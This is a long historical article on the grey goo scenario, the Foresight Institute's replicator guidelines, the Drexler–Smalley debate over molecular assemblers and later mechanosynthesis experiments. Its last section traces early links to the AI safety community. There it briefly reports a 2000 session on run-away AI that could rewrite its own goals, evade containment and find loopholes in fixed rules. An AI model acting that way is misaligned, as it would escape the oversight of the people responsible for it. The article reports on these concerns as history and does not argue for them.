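# Grey goo, the Foresight Institute and the Drexler–Smalley debate as a precedent in arguments about AI risk

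## The grey goo warning and how Drexler revised it, 1986–2004

Grey goo is a hypothetical catastrophe in which microscopic self-copying machines escape into the natural world and turn living matter into more machines. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* as one danger of a manufacturing technology that still does not exist. That year Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a non-profit in California, to prepare society for the technology. The chemist Richard Smalley later argued that the machines were impossible, and in 2004 Drexler dismissed the grey goo scenario as obsolete.

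People who argue about AI risk now cite the episode for opposite purposes. Some treat it as a case of clever people frightening the public with a machine that never arrived. Others trace part of today's AI safety community back to the people around Foresight. Both uses depend on what Drexler warned of and how much of it he later retracted, which popular retellings have blurred.

### Assemblers, and why they would copy themselves

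"Nanotechnology" now covers any engineering at the scale of nanometres (billionths of a metre), including the particles in sunscreen. Drexler used it to mean only molecular manufacturing, which is building products by mechanically positioning reactive molecules so that each one bonds in a chosen place. An assembler is the proposed machine that would do the positioning. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints the 1986 description at length. In that description, the assembler looks like a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads instructions from a molecular tape, conveyors bring in groups of atoms, and the arm adds them to the workpiece at about a million a second.

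An arm that places a million carbon atoms a second is far too slow to make anything a person could hold. In a year it places about 3 × 10¹³ atoms, which weigh a little over half a nanogram. Even rounding up to a nanogram (a billionth of a gram), making a kilogram a year would take about 10¹² arms, or a trillion, which is too many to build one by one. But an assembler that can build almost any molecular structure can build another assembler, and forty doublings from a single assembler give 2⁴⁰, or 1.1 trillion. Drexler proposed this copying as the way to get from a laboratory curiosity to an industry.

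He also worked through an example of a complete self-replicator, a machine that copies itself without outside direction. He estimated that its parts would contain under 150 million atoms, about 100 million of them in an onboard computer, but assumed a billion to leave a margin. At a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 doublings, and 2³⁶ is 68.7 billion, which matches the book's "over 68 billion". The arithmetic also supports Drexler's next claim, that the copies would weigh a ton in less than a day. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so a ton is about 5 × 10¹⁹ replicators, which would take 66 doublings, or a bit over 18 hours.

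The setting of Drexler's example matters as much as the numbers. His replicator floats in "a bottle of chemicals", and he wrote in the same passage that assemblers would need materials, energy and instructions before they could copy anything. A popular retelling in the home-computing magazine Compute! (1987) kept the quarter-hour copying time and the 68 billion copies, but left out the bottle and had the copies built from "air or mud". The arithmetic shows how fast copies accumulate when suitable feedstock is always available. Whether a machine could find and digest its own feedstock outdoors is a separate and much harder engineering question, and most of the later argument was about this question.

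### What the book said about goo

Drexler discussed replicators spreading outdoors in chapter 11. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells might crowd out real vegetation and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. Omnivorous artificial "bacteria" might blow about like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust "in a matter of days". He warned that such replicators could be too small, tough and quick to stop, "at least if we make no preparation". He explained that masses of replicators need not be grey or gooey. He liked the term because it conveyed that a machine could outcompete all of life without being valuable, and could still be less interesting than one species of crabgrass. He concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers."

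Freitas and Merkle list writers in every decade from the 1910s onwards who worried that self-copying machines might displace living things. They credit *Engines of Creation* with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular-scale replicators. One of those safeguards was an "active shield" of defensive nanomachines that would act as a sort of immune system for the biosphere.

In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) recalled that he had included a worst case because he feared readers would be so enamoured of the benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that they would ignore the downsides.

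### How the fear spread

Many campaigners first learned of grey goo from Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. His *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because the products of all three might copy themselves. He reasoned that one self-copying robot can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He reprinted the grey goo passage and added that such an end could come from "a simple laboratory accident".

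Joy had spoken at Foresight's first nanotechnology conference in 1989, but lost interest after physicists persuaded him that the machines might not work, or not soon. His interest returned in the summer of 1999, when he heard that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. From this he judged the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years". The inference was weak, because a molecule that switches a current is a long way from a machine that builds with molecules. By 2020, no one was close to building an assembler.

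His remedy was "relinquishment", which meant giving up certain lines of research. He thought Drexler's shield too dangerous to build because it might attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. His position made these views news, and Markoff (2000) reported them as a break with the technology industry's habitual optimism. According to Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, the essay introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades, and one of those groups, ETC, went on to call for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. The moratorium would have covered a whole field of ordinary chemistry and materials science, not only the hypothetical machine that had caused the original worry.

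Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* (2002) dramatised the fear with a story about swarms of tiny self-reproducing robots that escape and hunt people. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, cites the novel as part of the debate, along with a sceptical review of it by the physicist Freeman Dyson.

### Freitas does the sums

The same month Joy's essay appeared, Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made a first attempt to calculate how fast self-replicating machines could consume the biosphere, which he called "ecophagy". Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, began with the assumptions that would let the goo spread fastest. All living matter weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and is about 23 per cent carbon, so carbon-based machines could reach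 a total mass of roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. He assumed that the smallest plausible replicator would have 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds. If mass grows as M = M₀e^(t/τ), with τ the copying time, one such machine would reach that total mass in about 76 copying times, or 7,600 seconds, which is a little over two hours.

He then added physical limits. Machines drifting on the wind at ten metres a second from a single release site would need more than three weeks to reach the far side of the planet, although releasing them at many sites at once would avoid this limit. Shortages of some elements could also slow copying. The published designs call for so much more sulphur than living things contain that searching for it could multiply the copying time by up to 41.

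The tightest limit Freitas found was heat. Rearranging carbon-rich molecules gives off about 100 megajoules per kilogram of finished machine, and goo that worked too quickly would boil or burn the material it was consuming. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only 4°C, which he took as the threshold for immediate detection, would need about 20 months to finish. Faster ones would run hotter and be detected sooner.

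Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined allowed early detection by vigilant monitoring, but his own figures make this less reassuring. Drexler had calculated that, in theory, the waste heat might fall to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, and at that figure the final doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling any water. Freitas set the case aside because nobody had a design that efficient. He also considered "gray dust", airborne replicators that live on sunlight and carbon dioxide. In one version, they dim the sun by 1 per cent after 1.85 days and block it out after 2.0 days, which leaves about three and a half hours to respond. He proposed better dust monitors and a fleet of defensive nanorobots that would trail a fine net through the whole atmosphere. His conclusion therefore depends on close monitoring already being in place and on defenders already having the same technology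 as the attacker.

Freitas was more convincing about accidents. A machine that can digest every kind of living matter has to solve many specialised problems at once, and he thought it "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident". He therefore aimed his policy advice at deliberate work, calling for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with free-foraging replicators in non-biological hardware. Four years before Drexler publicly revised his warning, a researcher in the field had already shifted the main concern from accidents to malice.

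### The Foresight Guidelines

Foresight had meanwhile been trying to write rules, and on 19–21 February 1999 it held a workshop in Monterey, California, with its sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. The dozen named participants included Drexler, Peterson, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle and Neil Jacobstein, who led much of the later drafting. They were still debating whether their draft was ready for wide publication when Joy's essay appeared. They invited him to a session in May 2000, and he suggested that developers should have to carry insurance.

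In the version that the Foresight Institute published in June 2000, the central rule is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Much of the rest is advice on how to design machines that could not break it:

- Make the machine depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that no natural environment contains.
- Send the copying instructions by broadcast, so that a machine out of range cannot reproduce.
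- Encrypt any stored blueprint so that a single copying error scrambles the whole of it, which rules out evolution by mutation.
- Build in a termination date, and have replicating systems leave an audit trail.

The Foresight Guidelines called for self-regulation first and did not endorse any treaty, on the grounds that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it.

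Foresight's June 2000 rules governed machines that nobody could build. Chemists at the time complied with the central rule just by doing their ordinary work, so their compliance didn't show whether people would follow it once they had a reason to break it. The rules also didn't mention inhaling nanoparticles, the hazard that was actually present in laboratories. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* describes the need to study the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles as the one point of nanotechnology policy on which a broad consensus was forming. Foresight added a warning about inhaling them in its October 2004 revision.

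The Foresight drafters had in mind the precedent of Asilomar, a few miles from Monterey, where biologists met in February 1975 to decide how to proceed safely with recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then issued guidelines, and the drafters noted with approval that privately funded laboratories voluntarily submitted their experiments for review. The parallel is weak on the most important points. The biologists at Asilomar could already do the experiments and had paused some of them, and the NIH paid for much of the research it was regulating. Foresight had no experiments to pause and no grants to withhold. It could fairly cite Asilomar only to show that researchers sometimes accept rules before anyone gets hurt. The case for writing the rules decades early rests on a separate claim, that safe designs are easiest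 to choose before anybody has invested in dangerous ones, and Asilomar provides little evidence for or against it.

### The 2004 revision

In June 2004 the journal *Nanotechnology* published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a short paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, the director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. They still held that a useful molecular industry would need a vast number of tiny fabricators and would get them by doubling, but they proposed doubling nanofactories instead of free-moving assemblers. A nanofactory is a fixed, desktop-sized factory full of molecular fabricators, which makes small parts and joins them into larger ones.

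A nanofactory can make another nanofactory. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) had already set out a design meant to do so. Such a system is called autoproductive, meaning that it can make a duplicate of itself, but only with outside instructions and prepared materials. A blacksmith's tools are autoproductive in this sense, since a smith can use them to forge a second set, and nobody worries that they will replicate out of control.

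To replicate out of control, a machine has to move, or it will exhaust the material within reach. It also has to carry a complete description of itself and the means to read it, and to break down raw natural matter, such as leaves, soil and bacteria, into usable feedstock. An autoproductive nanofactory can do without these abilities because it sits on a desk, takes its instructions from outside and is supplied with prepared chemicals. Leaving out the onboard computer also makes the machine much simpler, since the computer accounted for about two-thirds of the replicator's atoms in Drexler's 1986 parts list. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, whose list of requirements Freitas and Merkle quote, adds a protective shell against sunlight and stray chemicals. A fabricator removed from the factory has none of these things. In its Guidelines of October 2004, the Foresight Institute compared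 such a fabricator to a light bulb pulled from its socket.

This is partly a matter of definition. The same Guidelines count a machine as a self-replicator only if it contains both the tools and the instructions for building another, so a nanofactory whose instructions are stored on a separate computer does not count. That argument would be weak on its own. The physical differences are a stronger argument, because a thief who stole a nanofactory with its computer and files would still have a bulky appliance that stops when the chemicals run out.

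Phoenix and Drexler also argued that manufacturers had no economic reason to develop a self-contained replicator, because it is harder to design and less efficient as a means of production. They thought weapons would be easier to build than goo and far more likely to attract money, and they wanted the discussion of dangerous systems to move to military competition and arms control. Drexler made the same point to a wider public that month, saying that the danger lay chiefly in what people would choose to do with the technology and hardly at all in accidents with nanomachines.

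Foresight then rewrote its Guidelines to match. The October 2004 version was a set of scorecards on which professionals, companies and governments could rate their own compliance with each item from 0 to 5. One item, added since 2000, was that designs for molecular manufacturing should use no self-replicating machines.

### How much Drexler took back

The headlines presented Drexler as retracting his warning. The Institute of Physics, which publishes the journal, titled its press release "Nanotechnology Pioneer Slays Grey Goo Myths", and the Foresight Institute's own title, *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), was only a little milder. Drexler complained that one Australian newspaper had reported him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and then, two sentences later, as warning of powerful new weapons.

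In 1986 Drexler presented replicating assemblers as the way to achieve molecular manufacturing, which made a catastrophic accident a risk of the technology itself. By 2004 he had withdrawn that view, arguing that the industry could do without such machines and so didn't need to plan for the accident. He called the scenario an "obsolete distraction". He also regretted its alliterative name and wished he had talked about desktop factories sooner.

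Two claims survived Drexler's revision of the warning. Drexler wrote that runaway replication "is not forbidden by physical law", so a sufficiently determined group might build a replicator on purpose. Phoenix and Drexler also wrote that building anything like a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine "can and should be prohibited", which suggests they did not consider the danger merely a myth.

The paper came out when grey goo had become an embarrassment to everyone seeking money for nanotechnology and Smalley was publicly attacking the whole idea, so its timing invites suspicion. Drexler says that researchers studying molecular manufacturing had begun to discard small self-replicating systems more than ten years earlier. Freitas's paper of 2000 and Phoenix's design of 2003 at least show that the main ideas were circulating before the press releases. The revision looks like a genuine change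 of design that Drexler was slow to publicize. But the change was only on paper, since nobody had built an assembler by 1986 or a nanofactory by 2004. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology therefore claimed more than anyone could know when it wrote that molecular manufacturing posed "absolutely no risk" of accidental goo.

Drexler's allies Freitas and Merkle pointed out that someone might still build a free-living replicator even though it is inefficient and unnecessary. Phoenix's own organisation had named blackmailers and hobbyists of the sort who release computer viruses as people who might want to build one. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) still allowed that a sophisticated terrorist group could, "with considerable difficulty", engineer replicators able to spread in the wild. He wanted research on defences to begin before anyone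 tried.

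## The Drexler–Smalley exchange and what became of the technology

Guidelines and active shields matter only if somebody can build the machines. Smalley, a professor at Rice University in Houston, was the best-known scientist to argue that nobody could. He shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He was also a leading advocate of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's programme for funding nanometre-scale research.

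Smalley at first admired Drexler's work. He read *Engines of Creation* in 1991, later said that it had started his own work in nanotechnology, and gave the keynote talk at a Foresight conference in 1997. Afterwards, Pescovitz asked him for *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* what stood in the way of assemblers. Smalley answered that a robot's fingers would be too fat and too sticky to build with single atoms. He added that with a catalyst or an enzyme at the fingertip, "then I think you can do it", but he left out that exception four years later.

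### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, September 2001), Smalley asked how soon Drexler's robots would arrive and replied that "the simple answer is never". He reasoned that a chemical bond depends on every nearby atom as well as the two it joins, so a machine that adds an atom to a structure must control the neighbouring atoms too. Smalley assumed that it would need a separate arm for each one. Fingers made of atoms could not all fit in the space available, which is about a nanometre across (the "fat fingers" problem). They would also bond to the atom they were carrying and often fail to release it in the right spot (the "sticky fingers" problem). Finney (2001) sent excerpts to an email list in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics* and commented that people who knew Smalley's criticisms would find nothing new.

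The weak step in Smalley's argument is the assumption that each atom needs its own arm. The neighbouring atoms must be in the right places, but their own bonds already hold them there, and enzymes join molecules without gripping every atom. His objection about stickiness is better. A tool has to hold an atom firmly enough to carry it but loosely enough to release it, which is hard even with one arm.

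Freitas and Merkle add that both problems are objections to mechanosynthesis (chemistry in which a mechanical device brings the molecules together) and are unrelated to self-replication. Bacteria copy themselves, so Smalley's "never" could only apply to dry, mechanical replicators.

### The four letters

Drexler answered in an open letter on Foresight's website in 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed it on 1 December in the feature *Nanotechnology*, with three further letters and an introduction by Baum (2003).

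In the open letter, Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. He said he had never proposed gripping individual atoms. He wanted to position reactive molecules, and his assemblers, "like enzymes and ribosomes", did not need what he called "Smalley fingers". (Ribosomes are the molecular machines that build proteins in living cells.) He was right about this, since the assembler he described in 1986 had one arm, which received its atoms in groups. But that arm would still have to release the atoms, and the letter addressed the problem of sticking only by comparing assemblers to enzymes.

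Smalley built his reply on that comparison. He apologised for any offence, agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, and asked where a nanobot would get them and how it would detect a broken one. Enzymes work only in water, he wrote, so a machine that relied on them could not make crystalline silicon, steel, copper or most other engineering materials. A machine that worked without water would need a whole area of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries".

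Smalley overstated both halves of the dilemma. A committee of the US National Research Council, in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), later pointed to the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis, which does not operate in a watery environment. Manufacturers already grew diamond and silicon from vapour without enzymes. But they lacked a dry chemistry that could repeatedly put a chosen molecule in a chosen place, and Smalley's question about that was fair.

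In his second letter, Drexler chose the dry option. His nanofactories would contain "no enzymes, no living cells, no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, whereas ordinary chemistry relies on solvents and random motion. He argued that holding the reactants in place would prevent most side reactions by keeping molecules from meeting where they shouldn't. For well-chosen reactants, he expected about a million operations a second, as reliable as a computer's switches. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the engineer would change the position, the reactants or the neighbouring groups, or choose a different product. He referred Smalley to his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, for details on control, transport and broken parts.

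Drexler's reply answered Smalley's objection about fingers and his question about water. An illustration printed with the letters also showed a possible way around the stickiness problem, in which the tool pushes a reactive carbon group into a strained bond on the workpiece, twists 90 degrees to weaken its own hold and pulls free. Drexler claimed that his analysis had survived a decade of scrutiny, but he cited no experiment in which a machine had built anything this way.

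Smalley's last letter dropped the argument about fingers and made a better one. Pushing two molecules together will cause some reaction, he wrote, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He argued that the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions, and a robot arm controls only a few of those dimensions. He had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reactions that would work reliably could be anything but "a very, very short list". That is a claim about how many reactions work, which only experiments can settle, and it is a much weaker claim than "never". Smalley then treated Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a silent admission that the idea could not work, which does not follow.

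Smalley ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had spoken to about 700 Houston schoolchildren and read the 30 best of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half the writers assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. The charge had no bearing on the chemistry. Smalley still had to show by other means that the machines were impossible, and if they were possible, the children had some reason to worry.

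Neither man proved his case. To justify saying "never", Smalley had to rule out every possible set of tools and reactions, but he had ruled out only a many-fingered design that Drexler did not propose. Drexler needed at least one demonstration but had only calculations. In the same year, a team had moved selected atoms on a silicon surface by mechanical force alone, but neither man mentioned it.

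### What each had at stake

Smalley wanted public money for nanotechnology and thought that talk of its dangers threatened that funding. The Foresight Institute reported that he backed the government's initiative and, in the same remarks, called nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy". If the machines were impossible, their dangers were no reason to withhold money from the rest of the field. Drexler, by contrast, argued that the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the US and its allies essential, and that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to unilateral disarmament. Both his warning and the programme he wanted funded depended on the machines being possible. These interests don't make either man insincere, but they help to explain why the two argued about a question of reaction chemistry in a news magazine and in such personal terms.

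In *Small, but Determined* (2004), the historian of science Cyrus Mody describes Drexler as a futurist by background and contrasts his attitude to time with that of chemists. Chemists mostly work with the materials and instruments they have, while nanotechnologists of Drexler's kind work partly in a simulated future, on machines that require tools nobody has built. The letters fit this contrast well, since Smalley kept asking for a reaction that a chemist could run and Drexler kept replying with an analysis of what physical law permits. The contrast explains why they talked past each other, but not which of them was right.

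### The 2006 review

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and he got something close to one. A US law dated 3 December 2003, two days after the letters appeared, led to a National Research Council study of whether "molecular self-assembly" could be used in manufacturing. Self-assembly is almost the opposite of Drexler's proposal, since it relies on random thermal motion to bring the parts together, but the committee decided to look at his proposal as well.

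The National Research Council committee found no physical law that ruled out Drexler's idea, but too few experiments to judge it by. It said the attainable range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which flew within a few decades, and to then-current studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. The two comparisons fit the committee's uncertainty about whether the idea would work. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

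The finding undercut Smalley's claim that it could never be done, but gave Drexler no support for a crash programme. Further progress depended on someone showing that a machine could put a carbon atom in place and have it stay there.

### The Nanofactory Collaboration

In the early 2000s Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, and almost everyone involved was a theorist. The project aimed to build with diamond because it is stiff enough for tiny machine parts. Freitas and Merkle hoped to be assembling structures with many tools in parallel by 2023 and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030.

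One of their simulations, by Mann and colleagues, tested about the simplest useful step, placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool was a small carbon cage in which two germanium or silicon atoms held the pair. Bonding the pair to the diamond released about 3 electronvolts. Detaching the tool from the pair then took about 5, more than pulling the pair back off the diamond, so the pair tended to come away with the tool, which is the sticky fingers problem. The simulated tool failed to leave the carbon behind four times in five with germanium and every time with silicon. Two tools that met could also fuse or take hydrogen from each other, which would be a problem in a factory with many of them.

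A later paper, which used a more advanced simulation, reported that the germanium tool worked every time. Since simulations have given success rates of both 20 and 100 per cent for the same step, they cannot replace an experiment.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team in the collaboration. He had criticised the whole approach in a debate in 2004 and then agreed to test it. Work began in 2008, and ten months on diamond produced a few poorly resolved images. Diamond is so hard that touching it ruins the arrangement of atoms at the tip of the microscope's probe. After each contact, the team had to move the probe to a metal sample, restore it and bring it back. Without a clear image of the surface, Moriarty could not have told whether a reaction had worked, so he never got as far as placing any carbon. He moved on to silicon, and there the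 team got a tiny mechanical switch to work. The collaboration faded out in the early 2010s.

### Why it went slowly

In 2005, the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that full molecular nanotechnology would arrive around 2025. Twenty years later, the physicist Richard Jones, in *The slow road to digital matter*, grouped the explanations for its absence as political, practical or conceptual.

The political explanation is that a conservative scientific establishment blocked the work and took the money. *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022), published in Works in Progress, gives the proponents' version of this explanation. The planners of the National Nanotechnology Initiative spoke of building "atom by atom", but once the programme was running it defined nanotechnology as the control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres. This definition covered fine powders and bulk-made nanotubes, whose makers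 were quick to call their products nanotechnology. Some proponents think that fear of grey goo scared the officials off, in which case Drexler's warning helped to deprive his own project of funding.

Jones does not believe that politics was decisive. He argues that proving a Nobel laureate wrong would greatly help a scientist's career, and that the American dispute did not constrain researchers in other countries. If the technology were easy, he asks, why has China not built it? This is a good objection to the claim that molecular manufacturing was easy and merely suppressed, but it does little to counter the more modest claim that the work was hard and needed far more money than anyone had given it.

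His practical explanation is that Drexler and his followers, being mostly theorists, underestimated how hard the experiments would be. Moriarty's ten months are good evidence for this.

The conceptual explanation is that Drexler drew the wrong lesson from biology. Cells prove that molecular machines can exist, but they work in warm water, where molecules constantly jostle and surfaces stick together. Cells exploit these conditions through self-assembly and molecules that change shape. Jones notes that the approaches which did progress, such as folding DNA into designed structures, borrow from biology in this way. His objection applies most strongly to free-roaming nanobots, including grey goo, because they would have to operate in blood or soil. A sealed, dry nanofactory could in principle avoid the jostling.

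### Mechanosynthesis after 2019

Later funding came close to testing the proponents' complaint about money. In July 2019 the Government of Canada announced $40 million for CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that wants to manufacture products at the atomic scale (*Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader*, 2019). BetaKit put the whole project at $220 million, with $180 million from CBN's sister company, which prints banknotes and passports. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote papers that have come out of the project.

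The company's first advance was in the microscope. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal probe over a flat surface and measures a tiny current between them, but the experimenter rarely knows how the atoms at the end of the probe are arranged. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) describes the reverse arrangement, with a flat probe and tall, sharp molecules scattered over the sample. Each molecule gives an image of the probe and can also react with it, so the team knows the structure on both sides. To remove a hydrogen atom, they use a voltage to strip a protective iodine atom from one molecule, set the voltage to zero, and push the probe and molecule together. This worked in 27 of 28 trials.

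The company then tried the step that the Nanofactory Collaboration had failed at, but on silicon instead of diamond. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used a molecule that carries a pair of carbon atoms on a germanium atom. On bare silicon, the molecule left the carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, but it often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. A reaction occurred every time, and it was the wrong one in nearly half the cases, which is much what Smalley had predicted.

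Changing the conditions, the remedy in Drexler's second letter, fixed the problem. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) first covered the silicon with hydrogen and exposed only the two bonding sites they wanted. The same molecule now placed its carbon correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The team laid out nine pairs in the shape of an X and added more pairs on top of earlier ones to make four-carbon chains. To remove silicon, Blue and colleagues replaced the germanium atom with carbon and shortened the molecule's legs, and the new tool succeeded in all 163 attempts.

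Smalley's argument that simple mechanical motion cannot produce precise chemistry is therefore false as a general claim. These reactions happen on dry surfaces in a vacuum, with one tool that moves in and out along a line. Whether the carbon stayed stuck to the tool, the "sticky fingers" problem, depended on which bond broke first. The calculations were of little help in predicting this, because they put the two competing bonds within about 0.06 electronvolts of each other and, if anything, favoured the carbon staying on the tool.

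Smalley's "very, very short list" of reactions has held up better. The only reactions these teams have shown to work reliably are removing hydrogen, removing silicon, placing a carbon pair and extending a chain. They use a laboratory microscope, cooled to 4 degrees above absolute zero for the carbon experiments. Cowie and colleagues approach each site in steps of 50 picometres (trillionths of a metre) and take a new image after every step, whereas Drexler wanted a million operations a second.

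The error rate is an even bigger gap. At a success rate of 93 per cent per step, a structure that needs 100 steps would come out perfect less than once in a thousand tries unless the machine could find and repair its mistakes. The replicator Drexler described in 1986 would have contained nearly 150 million atoms. Blue and colleagues have begun to address repair by picking up stray silicon atoms.

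The proponents were right that funding would lead to progress, and Jones was right that the work is very hard. Six years after the Canadian grant, the company had published a way to remove single hydrogen atoms, and a few months later it had made an X out of 18 carbon atoms. Nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory, and nothing in these experiments can copy itself.

### The protein route

AI may speed up this kind of work, and some scenarios of human extinction by AI assume it will do so very quickly. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Jones doubts that AI will help much if the original plan rests on the wrong physics.

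AI has already transformed protein design, a different route that Drexler proposed in his first paper on the subject in 1981. As Works in Progress explains, he noticed that natural proteins serve as motors, cables and pumps, and suggested that engineers design new ones. Because such machines need water, he meant to use them only to build a second generation from tougher materials that could work without it. This was a possible way out of the dilemma Smalley posed 22 years later, but Drexler mentioned it only briefly in his second letter.

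Nobody could design a protein from scratch in 1981, but AI systems can now design them to specification. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for computational protein design and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for predicting protein structures with AI. Most protein designers want to make medicines, sensors or better enzymes, and nobody has yet used designed proteins to build Drexler's second generation of dry machines.

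## From the Foresight Institute to the AI safety community

Nobody built Drexler's machines, but the people who met to discuss them also discussed AI, and some of them went on to shape the field now called AI safety. In the chapter of *Engines of Creation* that introduced grey goo, Drexler had already named replicating assemblers and "thinking machines" together as basic threats to people and to life on Earth. He also expected automated design systems to produce molecular machines too complex for human engineers. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, a post from about 2009, says that people at its meetings had argued over which technology would come first since the first conference, twenty years earlier.

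Foresight's circle was certainly discussing powerful AI from early on, but it is harder to show that anyone in AI safety got the idea there. Most of the evidence concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who was 20 when he co-founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000.

### The gatherings of 2000

Foresight invited 200 people to Palo Alto for the weekend of 19–21 May 2000, which it advertised as *Engines of Creation 2000*, subtitled "Confronting Singularity". The singularity is a point at which technology, usually greater-than-human intelligence, changes the world too much for anyone to forecast what follows. The Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists patents, private currency and life extension among the topics, along with a session called "Assessing the Risks of Run-Away AI".

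Peter Voss, who led that session, asked participants to assume that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 30 years. Such a system could redesign itself and rewrite its own goals, and he doubted that anyone could contain or outsmart it. He asked whether people could predict or guide what it would want. In another session, Josh Hall argued that fixed rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics would fail because a clever machine would find loopholes, as corporations do in tax law. He asked how to make machines want to do the right thing. AI safety researchers still work on both problems.

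Yudkowsky "rushed out" version 2.0a of his design document *Coding a Transhuman AI* on 18 May to be ready for the weekend, according to a wiki, the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July. Six weeks later he was on the programme of the Foresight Institute's *2000 Fall Foresight Gathering* (2000) with a plan for making AI happen sooner, "because in his view we need it right now". The Singularity Institute gained tax-exempt status the next spring, and Foresight's news site announced it. *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* credited the news to "Senior Associate Eliezer Yudkowsky" and reminded readers of the Singularity group at that weekend's gathering.

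These records are good evidence that Foresight gave the new institute a platform, but they don't show that it was a Foresight offshoot. Yudkowsky had been writing about superhuman intelligence since 1996, mostly for email lists, and the new institute was based near Atlanta until 2005.

The economist Robin Hanson was also listed to lead sessions in May. In 2006 he started the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and LessWrong, the main online forum of the early AI safety community, grew out of Yudkowsky's posts there. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was on the September programme and began matching donations to the Singularity Institute in December 2005. But a shared programme doesn't show that Foresight introduced any of them to each other, and they had other chances to meet.

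### Outracing nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's own writing is better evidence than the guest lists. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he recalls a debate in 1997 or 1998 about whether it would be easy to defend against molecular weapons. Some people thought walls of diamond would work, but he pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear bomb. During the argument he noticed for the first time that humanity might not survive. He was already planning to build AI as fast as possible, and now he had a new reason to do so, because he wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology.

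This recollection came ten years later, but an email that Yudkowsky sent in January 1999 supports it. He had taken the problem from Foresight's circle but rejected its solution, active shields. He called them "a pipe dream" that might stop malfunctioning assemblers but would always lose to military ones. He wrote that humanity's best hope was "a quick kill via AI".

The only "halfway sane analysis" Yudkowsky had seen was *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud gave at a Foresight conference in 1997. Yudkowsky cited it by name twice for the premise on which his plan rested, which makes it the strongest intellectual link between the Foresight Institute and the AI safety community. The paper also contains the earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence", although the researchers who made the phrase popular arrived at it independently a few years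 later.

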